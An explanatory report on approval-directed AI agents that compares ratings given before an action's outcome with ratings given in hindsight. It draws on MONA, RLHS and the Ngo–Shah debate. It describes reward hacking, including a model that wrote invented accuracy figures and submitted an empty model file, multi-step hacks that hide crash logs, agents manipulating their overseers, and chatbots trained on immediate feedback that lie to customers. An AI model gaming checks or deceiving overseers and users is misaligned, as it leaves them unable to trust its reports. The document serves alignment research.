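# Rating an AI agent's actions before or after their outcomes are known: hindsight approval and outcome incentives

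## What is an approval-directed agent, and when does its overseer give the rating?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that picks the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. The overseer can be a person, a group of people, or another AI model. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote an influential early paper on training AI from human feedback, proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. Researchers still build on it, mainly because it might limit an agent to plans that people can understand, even when the agent is smarter than they are. Whether it does so depends on whether the overseer rates an action before or after seeing its outcome, which Christiano did not fully specify.

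### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, explained the proposal with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to actually rate anything. In the simplest version, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, Arthur asks it, roughly, what number Hugh would give on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is.

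A goal-directed agent has some measure U of how good different states of the world are, and it takes the action a with the highest expected value of U. Arthur instead takes the action with the highest expected rating from Hugh. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano later wrote this rating as V(a) and defined it as the extent to which the operator would consider a a good action upon reflection.

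The two kinds of agent will often do the same thing, since Hugh will usually rate an action by the outcome he expects. They behave differently when somebody has made a mistake. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and barely glances at the options. Arthur then behaves carelessly, and Hugh soon notices. Christiano called this failing gracefully. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, because a correction would get in the way of the goal. Christiano allowed for exceptions to graceful failure. For instance, someone other than Hugh might get the chance to enter ratings, and Arthur might start to act on those ratings as soon as it expected them.

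### Why the weaker of the two sets the limit

Christiano uses chess as an example. An optimal player makes moves that are actually good, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh would consider good after long thought. Arthur won't play a sacrifice whose point Hugh would never see, even if Arthur understands it, and can't play a move that Hugh would admire if Arthur is too weak to find it. An action has to look good to both of them, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the weaker one's ability. If Arthur can predict Hugh's verdict perfectly, it does what Hugh would have told it to do.

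Christiano argues that Hugh would want such an agent because the Hugh inside the procedure can be far more capable than the Hugh who owns the machine. He can think about each decision for much longer than it would normally be worth. He can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore and let the final move follow from them. Billions of small, well-judged choices could add up to better chess than Hugh's own. Hypothetically, he can also call on powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight". He can become more capable over time, as one approval-directed agent helps to oversee its successor.

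Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, likes the basic idea but doubts that the methods Christiano later developed to put it into practice, known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), lift this limit far enough. Suppose an AI is meant to invent new nanotechnology and proposes a line of research in terms its overseer has never heard of. In Byrnes's example, the overseer cannot judge whether the plan is worth trying.

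The same limit also has a use, which Byrnes explains by drawing on the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has a reason to manipulate or deceive the human, since a successfully deceived human will give a high score. But if Hugh judges the plan "Brainwash Hugh" before anyone has brainwashed him, he will give it a low score, and the agent will drop it. The protection depends on the present Hugh judging the plan, rather than the later Hugh who lives with its results.

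### Rewards, training and reward hacking

Arthur is a thought experiment. To the extent that developers can get this kind of behavior today, they get it by training, so the rest of this report uses some training terms. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns a situation into an action; in current systems it is a large neural network. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly run the policy, score its actions with rewards, and adjust the network to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.

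Training from human feedback bases the reward on people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

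Ratings made before the outcome is known and ratings made after it are both already in ordinary use. A rater who compares two pieces of advice usually sees only the text and does not know what would happen to someone who followed it. A program that runs code and counts the tests it passes is rating the code after seeing the result.

Neither method guarantees an Arthur. Training on ratings makes highly rated behavior more likely, but it does not necessarily produce a system that chooses actions because it expects approval. Christiano noted in 2014 that agents that maximize reported approval in test cases need not do so in general. The reward still determines which behavior training reinforces, and that is enough to cause problems because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for what the designer wants.

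This problem is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behavior that the designer would not want if they understood it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a five-step machine-learning pipeline and report the resulting model's accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never loaded the model. It then wrote plausible accuracy figures into the report and submitted an empty model file.

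Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 and found such exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. R1-Zero, whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained mainly by imitating examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Reinforcement learning is the main suspected cause of the gap, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two models differ in all their training after the base model. The percentages are also rough, since each model was tested on 40 single tasks and 35 chained ones. Some models with rates near zero on the standard tasks did worse on harder variants.

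The number of steps a hack takes matters for the timing of the rating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a two-turn coding task to distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step ones. On the first turn, the agent reads a problem in plain English and writes tests for it, and an AI grader rewards tests that are valid and correct. On the second turn, the agent writes the program and earns a reward for passing its own tests.

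Suppose an agent writes tests on its first turn and a program on its second. It can cheat by making the program recognize each test and return the expected answer from a list. This is single-step reward hacking, because that one action is enough to get the reward. The agent can cheat more subtly by writing correct but very easy tests, then a sloppy program that passes them. The easy tests earn no extra reward when the agent writes them, and the sloppy program would fail demanding tests. This is multi-step reward hacking, which the paper defines as hacking in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high total reward but individually insufficient.

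Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step hacks. Early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long enough plan can lead to situations that no human evaluator has seen before. They acknowledge that their preference for facing only single-step hacks is pragmatic and relies on designers keeping each step small enough to judge accurately.

### What "hindsight" leaves open

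Two passages in Christiano's essay are hard to reconcile. In one, he contrasts Arthur with an optimal agent, which may achieve results that Hugh would approve of but could not have anticipated. This implies that Arthur does not achieve such results. In the other, he lists hindsight among the things Hugh may use when rating.

In the chess example, if Hugh watches the game to its end and rates a move by who won, the move with the highest expected rating is the one most likely to win, whether or not Hugh could have seen why. Arthur then plays like the optimal agent that Christiano had just distinguished it from.

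Hindsight may instead mean only that the imagined Hugh has the general knowledge of a later time, without being told how this particular game went. The essay does not settle which reading is correct. In one version of the design, Arthur learns from examples and Hugh may rate any action at any time, so Arthur ends up predicting whatever Hugh will "retroactively input". But when Christiano considers a Hugh who knows for certain whether a bridge will hold, one of his remedies is to give the highest rating to whatever was best given what Arthur could know beforehand.

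Later writers use the term ex ante approval, or sometimes foresight feedback, for a rating given without having observed what the action led to. Hindsight approval is a rating given after the overseer has seen some or all of the action's consequences, real or simulated. The concern is that hindsight approval creates an outcome incentive, which is a reason for the agent to bring about whatever result the overseer will rate well, possibly by a route the overseer could not have foreseen.

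Even these terms can mislead, because "hindsight" combines three separate design decisions: when the overseer rates an action, what the overseer knows by then, and how far back training assigns credit for later rewards.

The overseer of an agent that books restaurant tables through a web browser could rate each click before the agent makes it, a second afterwards, or the next morning. The timing alone hardly matters. An overseer who rates Monday's clicks on Friday, but sees only Monday's screens, is still giving ex ante approval.

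What the overseer has learned by the time it rates an action matters much more than when it gives the rating. An agent booking a restaurant table might click on "Menu" when it should have clicked on "Book". In the discussion beneath a blog post about *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), Rohin Shah recommended that for tasks like this the overseer should see the page that loads immediately after the click, to catch silly errors. That page shows a small part of the outcome, but not whether the diners got their table. At the other extreme, an overseer could run the whole booking in an accurate simulator and rate the first click by how the simulated evening went. This is hindsight approval, even though nothing has happened yet in the real restaurant.

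The useful measure is outcome dependence, or how much a rating changes with the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues want to keep it low. They let the overseer consult forecasts, commission research or hear the agent explain why the action is a good idea, but not check what actually happens.

How far back training carries credit is a property of the learning algorithm, and the overseer may have no say in it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step 1 according to the sum

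r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at that step, r₂ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. An early action can therefore do well out of a reward that arrives much later. Myopic optimization sets γ to 0, so that training judges each action on its own immediate reward.

Shah described this as a "semi-orthogonal axis" to the choice between judging the process and judging the outcome, and both mixed cases are possible. An overseer may rate every step without looking ahead while the algorithm still adds up the ratings. The easy tests are rewarded in this way even though the grader gives them no bonus for being easy, because the second turn's reward is also credited to the first. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both sets of agents the same feedback and changed only whether earlier actions were credited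 with later rewards.

The reverse mixture, which is easier to overlook, combines strictly myopic training with an overseer who waits until the task ends and uses the final result to rate every earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, this reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning, with the overseer doing the calculation by hand. A later result can therefore affect how an early action is reinforced through either the training algorithm or the overseer's knowledge, and blocking one route leaves the other open. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, blocks both, but it requires the overseer to predict how useful each action will be.

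Christiano listed hindsight alongside computers and assistants as an aid to Hugh's judgment. A better computer improves Hugh's judgment but still limits Arthur to plans whose point Hugh can see. Does showing Hugh the outcome do the same, or does it remove the need for Hugh to understand Arthur's plans?

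## How does a rating given after the outcome change what the agent optimizes?

If Hugh sees the outcome before he rates an action, he doesn't need to understand Arthur's plans. Arthur then chooses actions based on its own forecast of their results, not on what Hugh would have predicted.

### Whose forecast counts

Let A(s, a) be the rating that the overseer gives action a in situation s without seeing its outcome. Under ex ante approval, the agent picks the action with the highest A(s, a). The agent may know a lot about the world that the overseer doesn't, but this knowledge only helps it predict the rating.

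Usually the overseer will rate an action by the results they expect from it. In that case A(s, a) is an average over the possible outcomes w:

A(s, a) = Σ F(w | s, a) · V(w)

Here F(w | s, a) is the probability the overseer assigns to outcome w if the agent takes action a, and V(w) is how good the overseer considers that outcome.

Under hindsight approval, the overseer waits, sees w, and only then gives a rating, A(s, a, w). The agent has to act before anyone knows w, so it picks the action with the highest average rating:

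Σ P(w | s, a) · A(s, a, w)

P is the agent's own forecast, and the overseer's forecast F no longer appears. Whether the overseer thinks the plan is absurd or brilliant doesn't affect the agent's choice, provided the overseer would give the result the same rating either way.

If P and F agree, and the overseer later rates each outcome just as they would have valued it in advance, the two sums are equal and the timing of the rating makes no difference. Hindsight can therefore change the agent's choice if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, or if the outcome changes the overseer's judgment. The plan "Brainwash Hugh" is an example of the second case, since it would earn a high rating afterwards even if everyone agreed beforehand about what it would do.

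### Two repairs

Suppose a shop's payment software keeps crashing, and an agent can repair it in two ways. It can undo last week's update, which the overseer has seen work before, or it can change a few lines in a part of the program that seems unrelated to payments. The overseer forecasts 0.7 for the familiar repair and 0.4 for the opaque one. With ex ante approval, the agent undoes the update.

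Now suppose the overseer instead rates the repair a week later, after looking at the crash log. The agent still expects 0.7 for the familiar repair. But it knows that the opaque repair has a 0.95 probability of producing a log that the overseer will rate 0.9, and that the rating will otherwise be 0. The opaque repair's expected rating is therefore 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent chooses it. It would make the same choice if the probability of success were anything above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. The overseer's forecast of 0.4, which implies a probability of about 44%, no longer affects the agent's choice.

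If the opaque repair really fixes the fault, the overseer benefits from rating it in hindsight. But the new lines might instead stop the software from recording its crashes. The log would look just as clean, the overseer would give the same 0.9, and the sum would again be 0.855. The true state of the software affects the calculation only by changing what the overseer sees. Ex ante approval is 0.4 for both versions of the opaque repair, so the agent passes up the good one as well as the bad one.

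Farquhar and colleagues discuss a real case in which a baffling strategy was a good one. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Overseers who rated moves by their own forecasts would have given it a low rating. Rating by results was safe in this case because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so the measure of success could not be wrong. A clean crash log does not guarantee success in the same way. When a strategy baffles people and the measure of success might be wrong, the strategy may be a discovery or may be exploiting the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that anyone will be able to tell which.

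### The bridge

Christiano's bridge example shows that knowing the outcome can lead to bad ratings even when nobody is hiding anything. Arthur, the agent, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that Hugh, who rates its actions, already knows whether the bridge will hold. Arthur therefore expects Hugh's rating to depend on the outcome, just as if he had waited to see it.

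Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour. It crosses, although few people would accept a 1% chance of falling into a river to save a few minutes. These ratings ignore the stakes, because a fatal crossing and a needless detour both score 0.

*Approval directed agents* suggests two remedies. Hugh can give a very bad rating to a crossing that ends in collapse and take off only a little for excessive caution. Or he can give the highest rating to the action that was best before the outcome was known, given the 1% risk. The table gives numbers for all three ways of rating, assuming the detour is the sensible choice.

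| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is actually best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour, 0 for a collapse | 0.99 | 0.995 | Detours |
| 1 for the best action ex ante, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Detours |

The scaled ratings only work if Hugh gets the scale right. If he took off 0.02 for a detour instead of 0.005, Arthur would cross.

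Christiano thought that Hugh should probably use both remedies, but they affect the outcome incentive differently. Scaling the ratings to the stakes corrects Arthur's attitude to risk, but Arthur still chooses actions using its own forecast of the outcome, and a repair that silences the crash log would still score well. Rating actions by whether they were best ex ante removes the outcome from the rating, but Hugh then has to work out what Arthur knew at the time. Christiano noted that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. If Hugh can't find this out, he has to use his own forecast, and Arthur is again limited to plans whose value Hugh can see.

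### Which parts of the future the agent gains by controlling

The calculations so far cover a single action. For an agent that acts many times, it helps to draw what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximize, and nodes for other relevant facts. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

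An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. Everitt and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent's decision be able to influence the variable. They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which in turn influence what users click on. This may give the system a reason to change people's opinions, for instance by making them more emotional and so easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The posts still influence opinions, but the opinions no longer influence the reward. This only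 works if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the system's posts changed their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues regard the redesigned system as a special case of their own method, in which a forecast replaces a result.

Their theorem applies the same test to a sequence of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i influences the state of the world at that step, which influences the next state, and so on. Each state influences a reward that counts toward the agent's total:

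aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i onward. In MONA, the method the paper proposes, training adjusts the action at step i using only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that action. The action still influences later states, but those states affect neither the reward nor the approval for step i. The agent therefore has a control incentive over only the state, reward and approval at that step.

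If the overseer looks at the state at step j before approving the action at step i, the diagram gains an arrow from that later state to the approval. The path from the action to the approval then passes through every state in between. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, the control incentive over those states returns, even though training is still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval that depends on observed consequences.

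The theorem leaves some problems unsolved. The agent still has a control incentive over the approval itself, so it can gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. The test also shows only whether a diagram allows an incentive, not how strong it is. And an agent may do something it has no incentive to do. The first step of a multi-step hack might happen to win approval on its own merits, and the agent would then only have to find the rest, which is easier than finding the whole hack. Farquhar and colleagues say this prevents a straightforward proof that myopic optimization rules out such hacks, though they think stumbling on one is much less dangerous than optimizing for it.

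### What a delay does

An overseer might wait for a while, but not until every consequence has appeared. Suppose they rate the repair to the payment software after a week. Let w₇ be what they have seen by day seven. The agent maximizes

Σ P(w₇ | s, a) · A(s, a, w₇)

where the rating A now includes the overseer's guess about everything after day seven. The agent optimizes results within the week directly. Later results count only through the overseer's forecast.

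If the overseer rates a software repair on day seven, a repair that the agent knows will fail on day eight scores as well as one that lasts, unless the overseer notices warning signs. A repair that causes trouble for the first week but then works for years scores badly unless the overseer can tell that it will improve. The agent also has an incentive to make the software look healthy on day seven, because the overseer will use what it sees then to predict how the software will perform later.

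The essay *IID vs Myopia* offers a general way to describe such cutoffs, by the weight the ith reward has in the nth decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the weight is γ^(i−n) for the present and later rewards. With myopic optimization, the weight is 1 for the decision's own reward and 0 for all others. With a window of a few steps, only the rewards inside it have any weight.

With weights like these, the agent isn't optimizing any one quantity. The essay suggests using game theory, treating each decision as a separate player with its own payoff. This helps explain why results after a cutoff can still influence an action. Farquhar and colleagues consider a version of their method in which training credits each action with several steps of reward. Suppose Monday's action gets credit for results up to Wednesday, and Wednesday's action for results up to Friday. The best action on Monday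 then depends on what the agent will do on Wednesday, when it will already be working toward Friday's results. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimizing for the whole period.

An agent that looks further ahead doesn't always earn a higher total reward. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the best possible total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

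### How later actions make a long plan pay

The outcome the overseer sees depends on the action they are rating and on everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose the agent can redirect the payment software's error messages to a separate file on Monday, and delete that file while tidying up on Tuesday. If it does only one of these, the overseer will find the errors on Friday and rate the week's work 0.2. If it does both, they will find nothing wrong and rate it 0.9. An honest repair would get 0.7.

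Let q be the probability that somebody deletes the file on Tuesday. If the overseer gives Monday's action the same rating as the whole week, the expected rating for redirecting the messages is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), which is higher than 0.7 when q is above about 71%. The same agent is in charge on Tuesday, and once the messages are in the file, deleting it raises the rating from 0.2 to 0.9. So q is close to 1, and redirecting the messages has an expected rating of almost 0.9. If a stranger were in charge on Tuesday instead, q might be close to zero.

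This is multi-step reward hacking, and Friday's rating reinforces both parts of it. With ex ante approval and myopic optimization, the overseer would decide on Monday whether redirecting error messages was a good idea. They might rate it 0.3, since it doesn't fix anything. Nothing the agent could do on Tuesday would raise that rating.

An overseer who waits until the task ends recreates ordinary reinforcement learning if they rate the action at step i by adding up the rewards that actually followed:

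A(sᵢ, aᵢ, w) = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i)r_T

where T is the last step. The average of this sum under P is exactly what ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes at step i.

The match is exact only if the overseer watches to the end and passes on the total unchanged. The overseer might instead lower the rating for a good result because they dislike how the agent got it. That would discourage methods the overseer can recognize, but also give the agent a reason to hide its methods.

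### Is a forecast of the outcome so different from the outcome?

The case for ex ante approval assumes that training an agent on forecasts of results differs importantly from training it on the results themselves. Richard Ngo doubted this in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020).

Ngo's first argument is mathematical. For any ex ante rating A(s, a), there is an ordinary reward R that makes the same behavior optimal for an agent that plans ahead:

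R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ · max A(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the last term is the highest approval that any action a′ could earn there. In the sum of these rewards over time, each subtraction cancels the approval the agent earns at the next step. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, only A(s, a) is left.

A far-sighted agent trained on R and a myopic agent trained on A should learn the same behavior. If A is a good guide to long-term results, both agents will benefit from thinking about those results. Ngo concluded that myopic optimization does not inherently prevent an agent from making dangerous long-term plans.

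The subtraction is essential because adding up far-sighted approvals without it can produce terrible behavior. Van Roy (2025) gives an example in *Reward Learning*. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach a goal with a large reward, it must pass through an intermediate state, where each step gives a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, which takes a long time to leave.

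Suppose the goal is worth 100 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose somebody gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads toward the goal. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, far more than it could get by moving on. It never reaches the goal, and by the original rewards it loses 1 per step, the worst possible average. Van Roy reports a theorem that even slightly confusing a state's reward with its value as a route to later rewards can have this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

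Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others, which Van Roy describes. People compared clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent trained on these comparisons stopped at the top of the ladder. According to Van Roy, people's choices reflected progress toward the key, and the training method treated that progress as rewarding in itself.

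Far-sighted approval is therefore a suitable target for myopic optimization, or for far-sighted training with the correction in Ngo's formula, but adding it up without that correction is dangerous. The contrast between the two forecasts still holds under the formula. R is calculated from A, so the overseer's forecast guides the agent under either kind of training. The protection comes from leaving observed results out of A.

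Ngo's second argument is that forecasts can make manipulation possible again. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, while an overseer rates each paragraph by how well the finished book is likely to sell. The agent plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph properly, the overseer has to predict the rest, and an overseer who predicts it in enough detail will in effect read the propaganda and may be swayed by it. If the prediction is too vague for that, Ngo argued, it will probably also be too vague to reward other plans that depend on details, such as making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

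This argument seems too pessimistic about tasks that people already know how to divide up. An engineer can approve a bolt because it matches the drawing, without picturing the launch. The argument is more convincing for plans that nobody has drawn up yet, where people would most want a superhuman agent.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to Ngo in 2020. He agreed that myopic optimization need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term, but argued that errors in approval tend to do less damage than errors in reward. In a boat-racing experiment, an agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would have disapproved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person assigning rewards could have noticed it too. Shah largely accepted this, but thought that people are better at judging actions than at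 assigning rewards.

Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences are. Shah expected that an overseer more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could also judge actions in other ways. Ngo had also mainly been considering such overseers, but expected them to rate an action by predicting its outcomes and judging those. Shah conceded that if the agent is more capable than the overseer, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences, and myopic optimization may have little or no advantage in getting the agent to generalize correctly.

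Ngo also conceded that his equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If an agent can raise the ratings it will get at some later step, a far-sighted agent has a reason to steer toward that step, but a myopic one doesn't. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to stumble on such opportunities if developers took basic precautions. That assumption looks less safe now than it did in 2020. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and exploited a gap in it, although it did not alter the script.

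Shah and Ngo agreed that ex ante approval, given before the outcome is known, demands more of the overseer. To rate an agent's email ex ante, for example, the overseer has to predict the reply instead of waiting to read it. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training the program to make it.

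## What goes wrong when raters must predict the consequences?

An overseer who rates an action before its consequences appear can mispredict them, and sometimes the agent causes the mistake. This happens most easily when the action is advice. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a television has the screen she wants. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, her rating reflects what the chatbot led her to expect, so training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising customers' expectations.

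In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this problem to argue for hindsight approval. They found that ordinary training from human feedback often produces what they call positive illusion, in which a model invents or exaggerates an option's good points and omits or plays down its bad ones. In their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, raters see a plausible outcome before giving a rating.

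In the earlier formula for ex ante approval, the chatbot can get a higher rating by changing the overseer's forecast F, even if the real outcome stays the same or gets worse. It can do the same with a separate rater who reads the transcript, if that rater's beliefs also come from the conversation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it convinces her that one of them is 90% likely to be 8K, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. She buys it and rates the conversation by that expected value, but the television is worth −1 to her.

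Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two averages. Let s be the state of the world, including the resolution of each television, and let z be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. In simplified notation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P_W(s) · EU(s, z)

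Here b is the customer's belief about the world, and P_W is the belief of a world model, an AI system that simulates what happens next.

The customer's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways. It determines what she buys, which is how advice should have an effect. It also determines what she believes about the televisions, so a false claim can raise the foresight value of a bad purchase. The hindsight value still depends on what she buys, but it takes the facts about the televisions from the world model.

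In principle, the rater could wait for the real outcome. An early workshop version of *RLHS* reported, from a theoretical analysis, that "simply delaying human feedback" reduces the problem. But real outcomes can take a long time, and letting people make bad purchases, or worse mistakes, to collect ratings raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore have the world model generate an outcome after the customer decides.

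A theorem in the January 2025 version of *RLHS* concerns how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose the rater compares two conversations and sees N steps of what followed each of them. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ again discounts later ones, then whatever happens after those steps can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 for N = 0 (ordinary feedback), about 3.1 for N = 10, and about 0.05 for N = 50. The ratings therefore approach those of somebody who watches forever as N grows.

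The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for people who care about the distant future. With γ = 0.99, the bound is still about 60 after 50 steps. The bound also covers only the error from stopping too early, not the error from an agent making the visible results look better than they are.

### How wrong can the simulator be?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can help even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's output can't influence the simulator's errors. If the simulator is a language model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt when it simulates the outcome. Making the rater too optimistic about a product then doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

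For example, suppose the simulator assigns a 30% chance to a television being 8K when it is not. Selling it has a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, however persuasive the chatbot is. Telling the truth, which leads to no sale, has a value of 0. Training on the simulator's outcomes therefore still favors honesty, even though its estimate is badly wrong.

If the simulator instead puts the chance at 70%, above the break-even point of 50% in this example, a sale is worth 0.4, and training rewards the chatbot for talking the customer into buying. The chatbot can't increase the simulator's error, but it can exploit it by steering customers toward products that the simulator overrates. An inaccurate simulator is good enough only if it usually ranks the options correctly.

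Keeping the simulator independent of the agent's output is also harder when the agent does more than give advice. A chatbot's description of a television does not alter the television, so the simulator can ignore the description. But to simulate the results of a software repair, the simulator has to read the code the agent wrote. The agent's output then affects the simulated outcome directly, and the agent might write code that works well only in the simulator.

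### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested their method in three simulated advice settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the marketplace. For each of eight features, an item's description could say that the item had it, say that the item lacked it, or leave it unspecified, which allowed 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations per category. Items also came in high, middle and low price ranges.

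In the marketplace, a customer had one essential requirement and could buy one of three items or nothing. The customer could not see the items' features and had to ask the chatbot, which usually knew them. In some scenarios the customer could not see the prices either, and in some they wanted the cheapest suitable item.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight language models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, reasoned about the options, chose one, then compared the service with that of another store's chatbot. For each chatbot model, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

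The paper compares three kinds of feedback from a simulated customer. With immediate feedback, the customer compared the stores without learning how the purchase had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item met the customer's requirement. With full hindsight, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, it first received all the available information.

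The simulated customer rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5, which Liang and colleagues converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They measured true utility separately:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the item lacked the required feature;
- 1 if the item had the feature and the customer had no price requirement;
- the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, if the item had the feature and price mattered.

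A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would therefore get about 0.77.

They also used two training methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model to score new answers throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B.

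| Training method and measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight | Full hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, satisfaction | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| DPO, true utility | −0.51 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO, satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| PPO, true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Customers of the PPO chatbot gave it almost perfect ratings but would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Only purchases that lack a feature the customer needed can bring the average below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have made one.

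PPO did significantly more damage than DPO under immediate feedback. This may be because PPO keeps searching for new answers that the reward model scores highly, so it has more chances to find persuasive falsehoods. With partial hindsight, the two methods reached the same true utility.

The scores of 0.18 to 0.24 are far below the maximum of 1 partly because sometimes no item was suitable, and then even a perfect chatbot could score only 0. Satisfaction also fell, from 0.97 to 0.41 with PPO, or from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the five-point scale. A company that judged chatbots by ratings at the end of each chat would probably prefer the one that misled its customers.

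Liang and colleagues report that hindsight also improved utility substantially in the restaurant and course settings.

### Three televisions and a dishwasher

In one sample conversation, a customer wanted an 8K television, and neither Option A nor Option C had that resolution. Llama-2-7B told the customer that both were 8K after it was trained on immediate feedback, but said that none of the options was 8K after it was trained with partial hindsight.

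In another conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot's product list showed two 8K sets, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set with no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly identified the two 8K sets, but then recommended the $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K. The customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

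A customer who hears that a television is both 8K and $400 cheaper will be pleased, and with immediate feedback, training takes only that pleasure into account. With partial hindsight, the customer learns the television's actual resolution before comparing the stores, so the false claim that it is 8K no longer improves the rating.

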